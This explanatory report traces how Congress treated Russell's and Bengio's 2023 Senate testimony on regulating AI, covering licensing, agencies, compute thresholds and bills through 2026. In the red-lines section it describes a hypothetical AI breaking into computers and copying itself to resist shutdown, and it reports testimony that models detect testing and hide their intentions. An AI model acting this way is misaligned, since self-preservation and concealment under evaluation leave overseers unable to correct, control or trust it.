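# What Congress did with academic witnesses' proposals for regulating AI

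## The hearings, the witnesses and how a proposal moves through Congress

In 2023 the United States Senate began asking company executives and university scientists what a law on artificial intelligence (AI) should contain. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had found a mass audience within months, and no federal statute dealt with the safety of such systems. The most prominent of the scientists were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems.

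The scientists wanted AI developers to need a licence that a government could refuse or revoke, and they wanted a new federal agency. They asked for red lines, which are behaviours forbidden to any AI system whatever its benefits, and for the recall of systems that cross them. They also wanted oversight of the computing power that AI needs, public money for safety research, and an international body. Members of Congress have since written some of these ideas into bills, often in weaker form, and left others out.

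### Three hearings

The proposals entered the congressional record mainly through a small subcommittee, the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. At a congressional hearing, members question invited witnesses, who also submit longer written statements, and the committee publishes the record. Hearings do not decide anything, but Blumenthal opened the series by saying that he intended it "to write the rules of AI".

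Three witnesses testified at the first hearing, on 16 May, whose official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). They were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had also founded AI companies. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each of them for two or three concrete rules. Altman wanted an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, safety tests that a model must pass before release, including one for the ability to copy itself, and independent audits. Marcus wanted a review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for medicines, a monitoring agency with authority to "call things back", and money for safety research. Montgomery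 preferred rules for particular uses of AI over rules for the technology itself. When Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pressed her on whether the country needed a new agency, she said she did not think so, but allowed that some AI tools might need a licence.

The second hearing, on 25 July, matters most here because Russell and Bengio both testified. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified alongside them. The session lasted a little over two hours, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists five senators as present. Four days earlier, the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, which Blumenthal called "unspecific and unenforceable". Amodei recommended that the government secure the supply chain for AI chips and models, require new models to pass safety tests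 before release, and fund research on how to test, since nobody yet knew how to detect every bad behaviour in advance.

Near the end, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things that Congress should do at once. Russell proposed creating an agency and removing systems that behave unacceptably from the market. Bengio added that about as much should be invested in safety as in making AI more capable. Amodei chose testing and auditing. He was "very agnostic" about whether a new or existing agency should run the tests, but he wanted them in place by 2025 or 2026.

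All three witnesses had signed a public statement that May which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and none argued that the danger was exaggerated. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, made that argument at the third hearing, on 12 September. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), he dismissed uncontrollable general-purpose AI as science fiction but accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors could face stricter licensing. Brad Smith, vice chair and president of Microsoft, supported licences for advanced models and an independent agency. The academic on the panel was Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, who warned that audits, transparency and ethical principles were "half measures" and asked for outright prohibitions.

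By then Blumenthal and Hawley had published a framework for legislation that proposed a licensing regime for high-risk AI development, run by an independent oversight body. Blumenthal hoped for a law by the end of the year. At the same session, Kennedy thought the Senate was "not nearly ready" to draft a well-designed bill and expected small steps.

### What Russell and Bengio proposed

Russell's *Written Testimony* starts from the rule in older industries, where makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants must show that a product meets stated safety criteria before they can sell it. Russell conceded that this rule is hard to apply to AI. Nobody knows how to write a criterion that would catch exactly the systems that threaten human survival, and no design is understood well enough for the law to require it. His proposals, set out under five headings, are largely a response to these two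 problems.

Russell's first heading, urgent regulation of current problems, includes licensing providers and registering hardware, software and possibly large training runs. He called these measures prerequisites for effective regulation. Registration is the lighter duty because the developer has to tell the government what it is doing but does not need approval. Russell thought neither licensing nor registration need be onerous, since restaurants need about ten permits to open and some 50,000 new ones open in the United States each year. The same heading covers the labelling of machine-made content, a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, and a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill.

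Russell's second proposal, a set of basic safety requirements, was the most distinctive part of his testimony. He argued that even if the law cannot define a safe system, it can name behaviours that no acceptable system would show. His examples were self-replication, breaking into other computers, defaming real people and giving guidance on biological or chemical weapons. He said that a system that does these things should leave the market immediately, and that every provider should have to build in a working way to shut its system down. He called these conditions necessary but not sufficient, since a system could meet them all and still do harm. He expected the main benefit to be indirect, because a company that risks losing its product has a strong reason to find out how it works.

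The other three headings are a new regulatory agency, international coordination and safety research. Russell wanted the agency to have power to make rules because, he argued, the technology changes faster than Congress can legislate. He cited the European Union, which had to add a new section to its draft AI Act when large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, appeared midway through the drafting. He called an international coordinating body essential but did not choose a particular structure for it. He also asked for far more federal support for safety research than the small programme that the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science, had recently begun.

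Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony*, organised his case differently, around the conditions that must hold for an AI system to cause major harm. He counted four and treated each as a choke point where policy can act:

- Access concerns who may use or modify powerful systems, and under what duties. His comparison was with airline pilots, whom society selects for skill and trustworthiness.
- Misalignment is the gap between what a system does and what its operators and society intend. He would ban powerful systems whose developers cannot show convincingly that they are safe.
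- Raw intellectual power depends on the sophistication of a system's algorithms, on its computing resources and on its data.
- Scope of actions is the system's ability to affect the world, whether directly, as through the internet, or by way of the people it influences.

The scheme is useful because a government can lower the risk at any of the four points without first solving the others. For example, a badly aligned system can do less damage if it has no access to weapons or networks.

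Bengio proposed three lines of action based on the four factors. The first is national and multilateral regulation, with mandatory independent audits and criminal penalties, to restrict or prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities. The second is a large increase in open research on safety and governance. The third is research on countermeasures against "rogue" AI, meaning systems that escape human control or serve people with harmful aims. He wanted this research done in a network of highly secure laboratories, preferably non-profit and independent of any government, under the oversight of several countries. Asked about countermeasures at the hearing, he estimated that good regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, but did not explain how he had reached that figure. Even with that reduction, he wanted countermeasures because he did not expect rules to stop people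 who ignore them.

He also suggests licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems, and registration of any advanced AI trained with more than a specified amount of compute. The term "compute" needs explaining because many later bills depend on it.

### Compute and compute thresholds

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. It can be counted in chips or in arithmetic operations. Training is the long calculation that adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well, and a common rule of thumb estimates its size as

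operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training text.

Russell described the ChatGPT of 2023 as having 175 billion parameters and being trained on several hundred billion words of text. If the total is taken as 300 billion words and each word counts as one unit, the rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3 × 10^23 operations.

A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a legal duty applies. American proposals have often set it at 10^26, roughly three hundred times the figure just calculated, to cover only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Legislators like such thresholds because a developer can work out before training whether a model will exceed one, when nobody can yet say what the finished model will be able to do. But in Bengio's own account, computing resources are one of three ingredients of raw intellectual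 power. Better algorithms or better data can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold covers less of the danger over time.

Witnesses disagreed about whether governments can control compute at all. Russell thought it essentially impossible to police the spread of software, but noted that very few producers make the most advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. Dally, whose company designs such chips, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that no nation or company controls a choke point in AI development.

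### The proposals side by side

The table lists what the three university scientists asked for. Bengio's support for a single American agency comes from his spoken remarks on 25 July, and Marcus's entries all come from the 16 May hearing.

| Proposal | Russell | Bengio | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | For providers of AI | For companies and people with access to highly capable systems | Safety review before wide release, as for medicines |
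| New agency | Yes, with power to make rules | Yes, a single agency | Yes, at Cabinet level |
| Forbidden behaviours | Self-replication, breaking into computers, defamation, help with weapons | Criminal-law limits on dangerous capabilities | None |
| Recall and shutdown | Withdrawal from the market and a mandatory shutdown mechanism | No separate proposal | Agency power to recall |
| Compute | Registration of hardware and possibly of large training runs | Registration above a set amount of compute | None |
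| Research money | Far more federal support | As much for safety as for capability | Public funding for safety research |
| International body | A coordinating body, perhaps with a joint research organisation | A treaty and a United Nations agency | An international agency and a joint research centre |

Hartzog has no column in the table because he proposed a different kind of prohibition. He asked the Senate Judiciary Committee to rule out certain uses of AI by companies and governments, including emotion recognition, predictive policing and biometric surveillance in public places. Russell's list covers things a system might do whether or not anyone wanted it to. A bill could adopt all of one list without including anything from the other. Later versions of several of the scientists' proposals appear in statements written for a December 2023 Senate forum on AI risk.

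### From idea to law

A proposal in Congress can take several forms before anyone votes on it. The loosest is a framework, which outlines what a law should do but doesn't include the legal wording. Blumenthal and Hawley's proposal was a framework. A discussion draft contains bill text, which members circulate for comment before introducing it. An introduced bill has a number, a sponsor and a committee to consider it. Any member may introduce a bill, and members introduce well over ten thousand in each two-year Congress, of which a few hundred at most become law. Cosponsors, the members who add their names to a bill, are therefore a better sign of support than the bill's existence, especially when they come from both parties.

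The first major step is the committee markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills never get a markup, because the committee's chair controls the agenda. The House of Representatives can pass a bill by a simple majority, but a contested bill in the Senate usually needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass identical text, and the president must sign it unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

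A proposal can also advance without a bill of its own. Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, and members attach unrelated provisions to it because few of their colleagues will vote against the whole act. A statute may create an office or authorise a research programme, but neither can do much until Congress funds it through appropriations, the annual spending laws. The president can also act alone by issuing an executive order, which directs federal agencies within powers they already have. An order can quickly require reports and set up offices, but it cannot create a licensing system that no statute supports, and a later president can revoke it.

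Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not become law by the end expires, however many cosponsors it has. Its supporters must then reintroduce it under a new number and start the process again. In May 2023, for example, Senator Peter Welch of Vermont told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he would reintroduce a bill for a digital regulatory commission that he had first offered in the House the year before. The 118th Congress, which held the three hearings, ended on 3 January 2025. The 119th ends on 3 January 2027, so any bill still pending in December 2026 will have only weeks left to become law.

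### Measuring what became of a proposal

Six outcomes, from least to most, describe how far a witness's proposal got:

- Vanished: no member of Congress put it into an introduced bill.
- Turned into a study: a bill orders an agency or commission to report on the idea, and requires nothing of AI developers.
- Sponsored in weaker form: a bill takes up the aim with a milder instrument, for example registration where the witness asked for a licence.
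- Sponsored intact: a bill contains the measure with its essential force, even if the wording and details differ.
- Passed: the House or the Senate approved the text.
- Enacted: the text became law, either as its own bill or inside a larger one.

A proposal's rating is the highest outcome that any version of it has reached. A framework or discussion draft does not count as sponsorship, but it counts for more than no response because it is a sign of interest. The scale excludes executive orders and state laws because Congress does not vote on them.

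The scale measures how closely a bill resembles what a witness asked for. It cannot show that the witness caused the bill, and senators were already discussing some of these ideas before Russell and Bengio testified. Graham and Altman had agreed on a licensing agency ten weeks earlier. On 25 July, Blumenthal listed licences and a new oversight body in his opening remarks, before any witness had spoken, though he had already read their written statements. Russell told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it had already discussed licensing, a national agency and an international body, "all of which I support". He then proposed additional measures, including the shutdown mechanism and compulsory recall. A later bill containing either of those would be stronger evidence of his influence than one that only called for licences.

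## Licensing AI developers and creating a new agency

Licensing had unusually wide support in 2023. Russell and Bengio asked for it, and so did Altman and Smith, whose companies would have had to apply. The bills that followed replaced it with narrower measures. A 2024 bill proposed a government review that starts from a presumption of approval, a 2025 bill proposed compulsory tests that no model can fail, and a 2026 bill proposed licences for the organisations that check AI companies.

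### What the witnesses asked for

Russell's written testimony called for licensing AI providers but only registering their systems and hardware. Both measures support his rule that providers must prove their systems are safe. If a provider could not do so, Russell wrote, "so be it". To show how far AI was from this rule, he cited food safety experts' view that sandwiches have far more regulations than AI systems.

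Bengio's written testimony proposes a broader licence than Russell's. It would cover individuals as well as companies, and come with monitoring of advanced systems and the people who work with them. Once a model passed a critical level of competence, only licence holders could have its source code or the trained model. Developers would also document their safety analysis before training, before release and afterwards, so that auditors could verify it.

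Russell gave four reasons for a new agency:

- An agency would bring much-needed AI expertise into the federal government.
- It could write new rules as the technology changed. During the drafting of the European Union's AI Act, some member states proposed rewriting the act's basic definition of AI to take in large language models, and the European Parliament added clauses to create an EU-wide AI Office.
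- The United States will find it hard to take part in global coordination if many agencies and committees share responsibility for AI.
- If AI becomes as large a part of the economy as forecasts suggest, the government will have to create an agency eventually.

The argument about rule-making is the strongest, because an existing department can hire experts and send a delegate to international talks, but it cannot issue binding rules on AI unless Congress authorises it to. The argument that an agency will come eventually is the weakest. It concerns only timing, and a sceptic could answer that Congress will know better later what the agency should do. Bengio wanted the same flexibility that Russell did. His model was Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, in which the law sets broad objectives and regulations supply the detail.

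### Four instruments that are easy to confuse

In later bills the words "licence" and "register" stand for several different duties. Motorists know the equivalents: the state licenses the driver, registers the car, requires an inspection and authorises the garage that carries it out. For AI, the four instruments are:

- A licence to develop or deploy is permission to build or release a model. An official can refuse it, and can revoke it later.
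- Registration is a duty to file information. Once the filing is complete, the official has no ground for rejecting it.
- Compulsory testing obliges a developer to let someone examine a model. Unless the law also sets a result that the model must reach, a bad result has no legal effect.
- Licensing of auditors means that the inspector needs permission. The developer needs none, though it may have to hire an inspector who has it.

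One question identifies a real licence: can an official who has seen the evidence forbid a release because the model is not safe enough?

### Licences in two frameworks

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on 8 September 2023, four days before the third hearing. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for protections against AI. The text that Blumenthal's office published would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition.

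The framework does not clearly distinguish registration from licensing, but it does include a licence. The oversight body could audit companies that apply for one, and each company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The framework also sets strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff to guard against regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees.

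These conditions all concern how a company runs itself, and none sets a result that a model must achieve, so a company could maintain every programme and still build a model that did badly in its tests. The framework does not settle whether the oversight body could then refuse a licence. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, observed that the government would have to define key elements before it could license AI companies. Its executive director had raised the idea of a new organisation "to license AI software" with the House Science Committee in June 2023, a month before Russell and Bengio testified.

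Blumenthal told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and wanted criticism. The two senators had produced no licensing bill by his target date, the end of 2023.

Four other senators proposed a narrower approach: Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and independent Angus King of Maine. On 16 April 2024 they sent a framework to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues who were preparing the Senate's approach to AI. The framework, which Senator Reed's office (2024) published, covers only the risk that AI might help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. It would apply to future models above a compute threshold of 10^26 operations if they are general-purpose or intended for work in one of those four areas.

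Before training a model, the developer notifies an oversight body. During development, it builds in safeguards against the four dangers and protects the model from theft. Before release, the oversight body evaluates only whether those safeguards are sufficient and decides whether to license the model. Licences come in tiers, so a low-risk model could be licensed for open-source release, while a riskier one might be licensed only for vetted customers or limited public use.

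This is a full licence for each model, because an official could refuse it on safety grounds. It comes closer than any of the later bills to the rule that Russell took from medicines and aircraft. But the evaluation would leave out the danger that most concerned Russell and Bengio, that an AI system might escape human control.

### A review that presumes approval

Romney's group spent the next eight months turning its framework into a bill. On 19 December 2024, Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). Its four cosponsors were Reed, Moran, King and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, a tracking page of the American Institute of Physics, lists no action after introduction. The bill expired with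 the 118th Congress on 3 January 2025, the day Romney left the Senate.

The sponsors no longer spoke of a licence. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, their summary from Senator Hassan's office, describes a new AI Safety Review Office that would design a "take-home test" for developers to run on their own models. The head of the office would then have 90 days to review a model's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The review would start from a presumption of approval, but developers who failed to comply with the act would face penalties.

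That presumption reverses Russell's burden of proof. He wanted the developer to show that a model was safe, whereas here the office would need a reason to object. The sponsors compared the process to the work of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American companies for threats to national security. Under such a system, most commercial deals need no justification, and the government intervenes in the exceptions. The office could still refuse approval, however, and S. 5616 is the closest of the bills described here to a licence for AI models.

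### Tests without a pass mark

On 29 September 2025, two years after he and Blumenthal released their framework, Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the U.S. Senate, with Blumenthal as a cosponsor. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme for evaluating advanced AI, again defined by a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Every developer of such a system would have to take part and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights (the numerical parameters that training produces).

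The bill would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system, including publishing it as open source, without meeting these duties. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no maximum.

S. 2938 would bar developers from deploying a system until they had participated in the department's testing. The department would assess how likely the system is to cause harm, for instance by deceiving its operators, and give the developer a formal report. A developer that had met its duties could release the system the next day, even if the results were terrible. The bill does not define participation, so the department might gain some leverage by arguing that a developer had not yet done enough. But unlike a licensing agency, it could not refuse a release because the system was unsafe.

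S. 2938 includes Russell's proposals for a licence and an agency only as subjects for study. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results, and suggest whether oversight needs a new office, a new agency or more money. The Secretary would update the plan every year until the programme ended after seven years.

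*Review* (2025), from the security legislation blog Chemical Facility Security News, accepted that the bill would give the Energy Department no regulatory oversight of developers. But it called the duty to supply information, backed by fines, a "de facto regulatory scheme" and thought active regulation was certain to follow. That prediction depends on later Congresses, because the department could not turn its own recommendation into law. The department also could not change the bill's definition of an advanced system unless Congress approved the change by joint resolution.

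*New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, reports that Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the Commerce Committee, became the second cosponsor of the bill, which is before that committee, in March 2026. According to the post, her support might be enough to get the committee to consider the bill, but opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938*, an unofficial tracking page, still listed the September 2025 referral to the committee as the last action.

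Blackburn has also drafted a much larger AI bill, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act* (2026), whose initials spell TRUMP AMERICA AI. One of its seventeen titles has sections headed "obligation to participate" and "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program", as does S. 2938. The testing scheme could advance as part of a bill that also covers chatbots, copyright and the electricity costs of data centres.

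### Licences for the auditors

House members proposed a different design in June 2026. Their discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have the government license private assessors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to Representative Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft would require a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework, which sets out how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The developer would also have to retain an IVO to audit whether it follows its framework and assess whether the framework is good enough.

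The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing body in the Commerce Department, would grant and revoke the IVOs' licences. The draft would establish CAISI in statute and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. The summary lists no licence for developers. Because the proposal is a discussion draft, it has no cosponsors or committee action.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill that followed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its text, dated 22 July 2026, names no other sponsor and leaves the bill number and committee blank. The bill sorts frontier model developers into tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI over the previous 36 months. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

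One clause of the FRONTIER Act creates a registration requirement that resembles a licence. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The statement contains only the company's names, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts, and the clause gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a truthful one. The penalty for not complying is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. For a company that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years, that is about one per cent of its average annual AI spending.

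The bill's substantive licensing requirement applies to assessors. An organisation that wants to become an IVO submits a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications and its procedure for correcting faults. The Under Secretary can license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Each very large developer must then hire an IVO and give it access to the developer's records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO reports simultaneously to the developer and the Under Secretary. An IVO can lose its licence if its methods become obsolete, or if models it has verified prove inadequately protected and it had not identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy.

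This arrangement has two weak points. First, the developer chooses and pays its own assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this with rules on conflicts of interest and funding. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Trahan's office, adds that the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent. Second, the duty to hire an assessor begins no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client, so it never begins if no organisation qualifies.

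The summary describes no federal power to keep a frontier model off the market, except emergency orders against models that present an imminent catastrophic risk. Like S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act expires on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.

The table sets each text against the four instruments.

| Text | Licence to develop or deploy | Registration | Compulsory testing | Licensed auditors | Support and last action |
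|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | For companies with the required safety programmes | Yes | As a condition of the licence | No | Two senators; not a bill |
| Romney group framework, 2024 | For each model before release | Notice before training | Yes, for four dangers | No | Four senators; not a bill |
| S. 5616, 2024 | Review before release, with a presumption of approval | Large data centres report owner and location | Take-home test | No | Four cosponsors; referred to committee, then expired |
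| S. 2938, 2025 | Recommendation only | No separate duty | Yes, without a pass mark | No | Two cosponsors; referred to committee |
| Great American AI Act, 2026 | No | None in the summary | Developer assesses its own models | Yes | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | No | Yes | Developer assesses its own models | Yes | One sponsor named; introduced |

The proposal to license developers is rated "sponsored in weaker form" on the scale of outcomes because of the review in S. 5616. The original proposal still has support outside Congress. The campaign group ControlAI proposes an American regulator that would license frontier developers under a three-tier system, with oversight before, during and after development.

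### The case against licensing

One objection to licensing is that it protects the leading companies. The cost of applying is a greater burden for small firms than for large ones, and established firms have the staff to help write the criteria. Dally told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI tools should be widely available, "not concentrated in the hands of a few powerful firms". The objection seemed more plausible because OpenAI and Microsoft supported licensing, although Altman had changed his position by 2025. Their support doesn't prove a selfish motive, since a company that believed its product was dangerous might also ask for rules that bind its rivals.

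Russell's comparison with restaurants, which need about ten permits and still open in large numbers, is only a partial answer. Restaurants know what inspectors will look for, but nobody has yet written the criteria for AI developers, and the delay could cost a developer more than the paperwork. Thresholds are a better reply. The Romney group, which did not want to keep out new entrants, confined its framework to the very largest models, and the FRONTIER Act's disclosure duty begins at $1 billion of AI spending. Below that level, a start-up that trained a frontier model would still have to publish a report on it at release and notify the government of critical safety incidents, but it would not have to register, publish a safety framework or pay for audits. Those heavier duties would apply only as it grew large enough to challenge the leaders, so thresholds reduce the problem but don't remove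 it.

Bengio treated concentration of power as a real drawback of his own proposal. He suggested that a substantial share of the licensed organisations should have a duty to spread the benefits of AI, through public funding or a mission to serve the global public. This would change who holds licences without changing the requirements for getting one. None of the texts in the table includes this suggestion.

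Open models are also difficult to license because their developers publish the weights, which anyone can then download, copy and alter. Withdrawing a licence after release would not remove the copies, so the regulator would have to make the right decision beforehand. Bengio's limit on access would end open publication of the most capable models. The Romney group's tiers would still allow it for models judged low-risk, but a regulator would have to predict how people might use a model after modifying it.

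Dally and Russell drew opposite conclusions from the spread of open models. Dally said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" and thought national rules could achieve little without cooperation among many countries. Russell thought Congress should act quickly because each new open model would make enforcement harder. Dally's point is an argument against any licence that only one country requires, since a foreign developer could publish a model that Americans download. To address this, Bengio proposed setting minimum standards worldwide and using trade barriers against countries that ignore them, but his proposal depended on an agreement that did not exist.

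The most serious objection is that a licensing authority would have no agreed safety test to apply. Russell himself conceded that nobody could yet write a criterion for the dangerous systems, prescribe a safe design, or identify the earlier systems whose further development might lead to dangerous ones. He called existing methods for making models safer, such as training them on human ratings of their answers, "highly porous".

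The texts in the table deal with the missing test in different ways. Blumenthal and Hawley would license companies that have the right procedures. The Romney group narrowed the question to weapons, where experts can at least describe a dangerous answer. Under S. 2938, the government would collect test results first, and a later Congress would set the criterion. The 2026 texts leave much of the problem to the IVOs, which propose their own benchmarks for the government to approve.

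The FRONTIER Act does define the standard that an IVO must apply. A developer has done enough to reduce catastrophic risk if a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. In simplified form:

expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of the harm

A model that would bring benefits worth $50 billion and could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe would meet the standard if the probability of catastrophe were below 5 per cent. If the benefits were twice as large, a probability of almost 10 per cent would be acceptable. The standard therefore allows more danger in a more useful model. It also replaces Russell's missing criterion with the assessor's estimate of a probability that no one can yet measure.

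Russell and Bengio replied more simply that the lack of a test is a reason to withhold permission. Bengio would ban powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe". He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper's remark that a plane would not get permission to take off if experts disagreed this much about whether it would land safely. The disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof. If developers must prove safety and no accepted proof exists, requiring a licence amounts to a ban on the most advanced models until the science improves. Most models will pass if the government must prove danger, because it lacks a test too. S. 5616 presumes approval, which puts the burden on the government.

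### Whether the work needs a new agency

The case for a separate agency doesn't depend entirely on licensing, since someone also has to receive registrations and run tests. Montgomery and others thought existing regulators could manage. Blumenthal answered at the September 2023 hearing that the country has laws on airline and drug safety and still needs specific rules for cars and medical devices. His argument supports new rules for AI, but an existing department could enforce them.

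The Romney group's framework, as Senator Reed's office published it, left the choice open and offered four possibilities:

- A coordinating body drawn from several agencies could combine their specialist knowledge.
- The Commerce Department already had a standards institute and a bureau that controls exports.
- The Energy Department had powerful computers, the national laboratories and long experience with classified information.
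- A new agency would suit risks that fit no existing agency's remit.

Members of Congress have mostly proposed giving the work to existing departments rather than a new agency. S. 5616 would have placed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department under a Senate-confirmed official. Eight named agencies would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more, and it could have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. This would have partly met Russell's aim of bringing expertise into government. S. 2938 would give the work to the Energy Department, but Chemical Facility Security News noted that the bill provides no new money. The FRONTIER Act would give it to the Commerce Department and create an Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce.

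The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the agency Russell described, because the Under Secretary could make rules. Representative Trahan's office calls this authority "narrow". It covers matters such as what a developer's safety framework must contain and how assessors get their licences. The Under Secretary could also raise, but not lower, the thresholds that determine which developers the bill covers. Russell wanted rule-making power so that regulation could keep up with surprises, but if smaller models became dangerous sooner than expected, the Under Secretary could not extend the rules to them without a new statute.

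The free-standing agency has remained an option in frameworks and required reports, apart from the digital regulatory commission that Senator Welch was already promoting before the hearings. An office inside a department also counts as "sponsored in weaker form", since it is a milder version of the proposal. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an Office of AI Security. With so little of the 119th Congress left, legislation to create the office would almost certainly have to wait for the next Congress, which convenes in January 2027.

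## Forbidding self-replication and breaking into other systems

The licensing proposals all needed a safety test, but there was no agreed one. Russell offered his red lines, behaviours that the law would forbid outright, to avoid this problem. The first two were self-replication and "cyberinfiltration", by which he meant breaking into other computer systems.

A scenario in Bengio's testimony shows why the two prohibitions belong together. Bengio imagined an AI with superhuman programming skills, internet access and a bank account. He asked whether anyone could rule out that it would infiltrate other computers and copy itself to several places to make itself harder to shut down. Even if neither step hurt anyone, the danger is that people would lose the power to stop whatever the system did next.

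Russell's other examples concern more ordinary harm. ChatGPT had invented a finding of sexual harassment against an American law professor and a bribery conviction for an Australian mayor. Russell wanted systems that defame real people taken off the market. He also suggested a rule against disclosing secret or proprietary information that had ended up in a system's training data. The voluntary commitments that AI companies had announced four days before the hearing also listed unacceptable behaviours, but he pointed out that the companies had promised only to give them "significant attention". He wanted a binding rule, possibly with fines.

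A product that violates any of these conditions is unsafe, which can justify removing it, but meeting them all does not show that a product is safe. For example, a system that never breaks into other computers may still manipulate its users.

Bengio's proposed criminal ban applied to dangerous capabilities, so a system could be illegal before it had done anything. He also suggested strict rules or bans on developing highly advanced AI by methods that might give it its own goals, until there was clear evidence of safety. His example was reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some outputs over others. In his testimony, Russell described a form of it as the last phase of ChatGPT's training, so the reach of Bengio's proposal would depend heavily on which systems counted as highly advanced.

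### Behaviour, capability and harm

Legislators can write AI rules that forbid a behaviour, a capability or a harmful outcome, and each kind of rule needs different evidence. In burglary law, the corresponding rules forbid entering a house without permission, forbid owning lock picks, or make the burglar pay for what is missing.

Officials can enforce a ban on a behaviour without waiting for someone to be hurt, but only after the first violation. They need a record of what the system did, and the developer usually holds it, which is the ban's main weakness.

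Officials can enforce a ban on a capability before a system is released, because they can test what the system is able to do. In May 2023, Altman proposed that models should have to pass a test for the ability to copy themselves. But a pass is hard to trust. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators in 2026 that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them and will hide their intentions. A ban on the ability to break into computers would also take a useful tool away from defenders, because finding and repairing a computer's weaknesses requires much the same skill.

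Harmful outcomes are the easiest of the three to recognise, and courts have long experience of awarding damages for them. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, targeted such outcomes in the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims when a system causes harm (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). In October 2026 Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Such laws deter carelessness, but the injured person must show that the system caused the damage, and compensation comes too late for a catastrophe.

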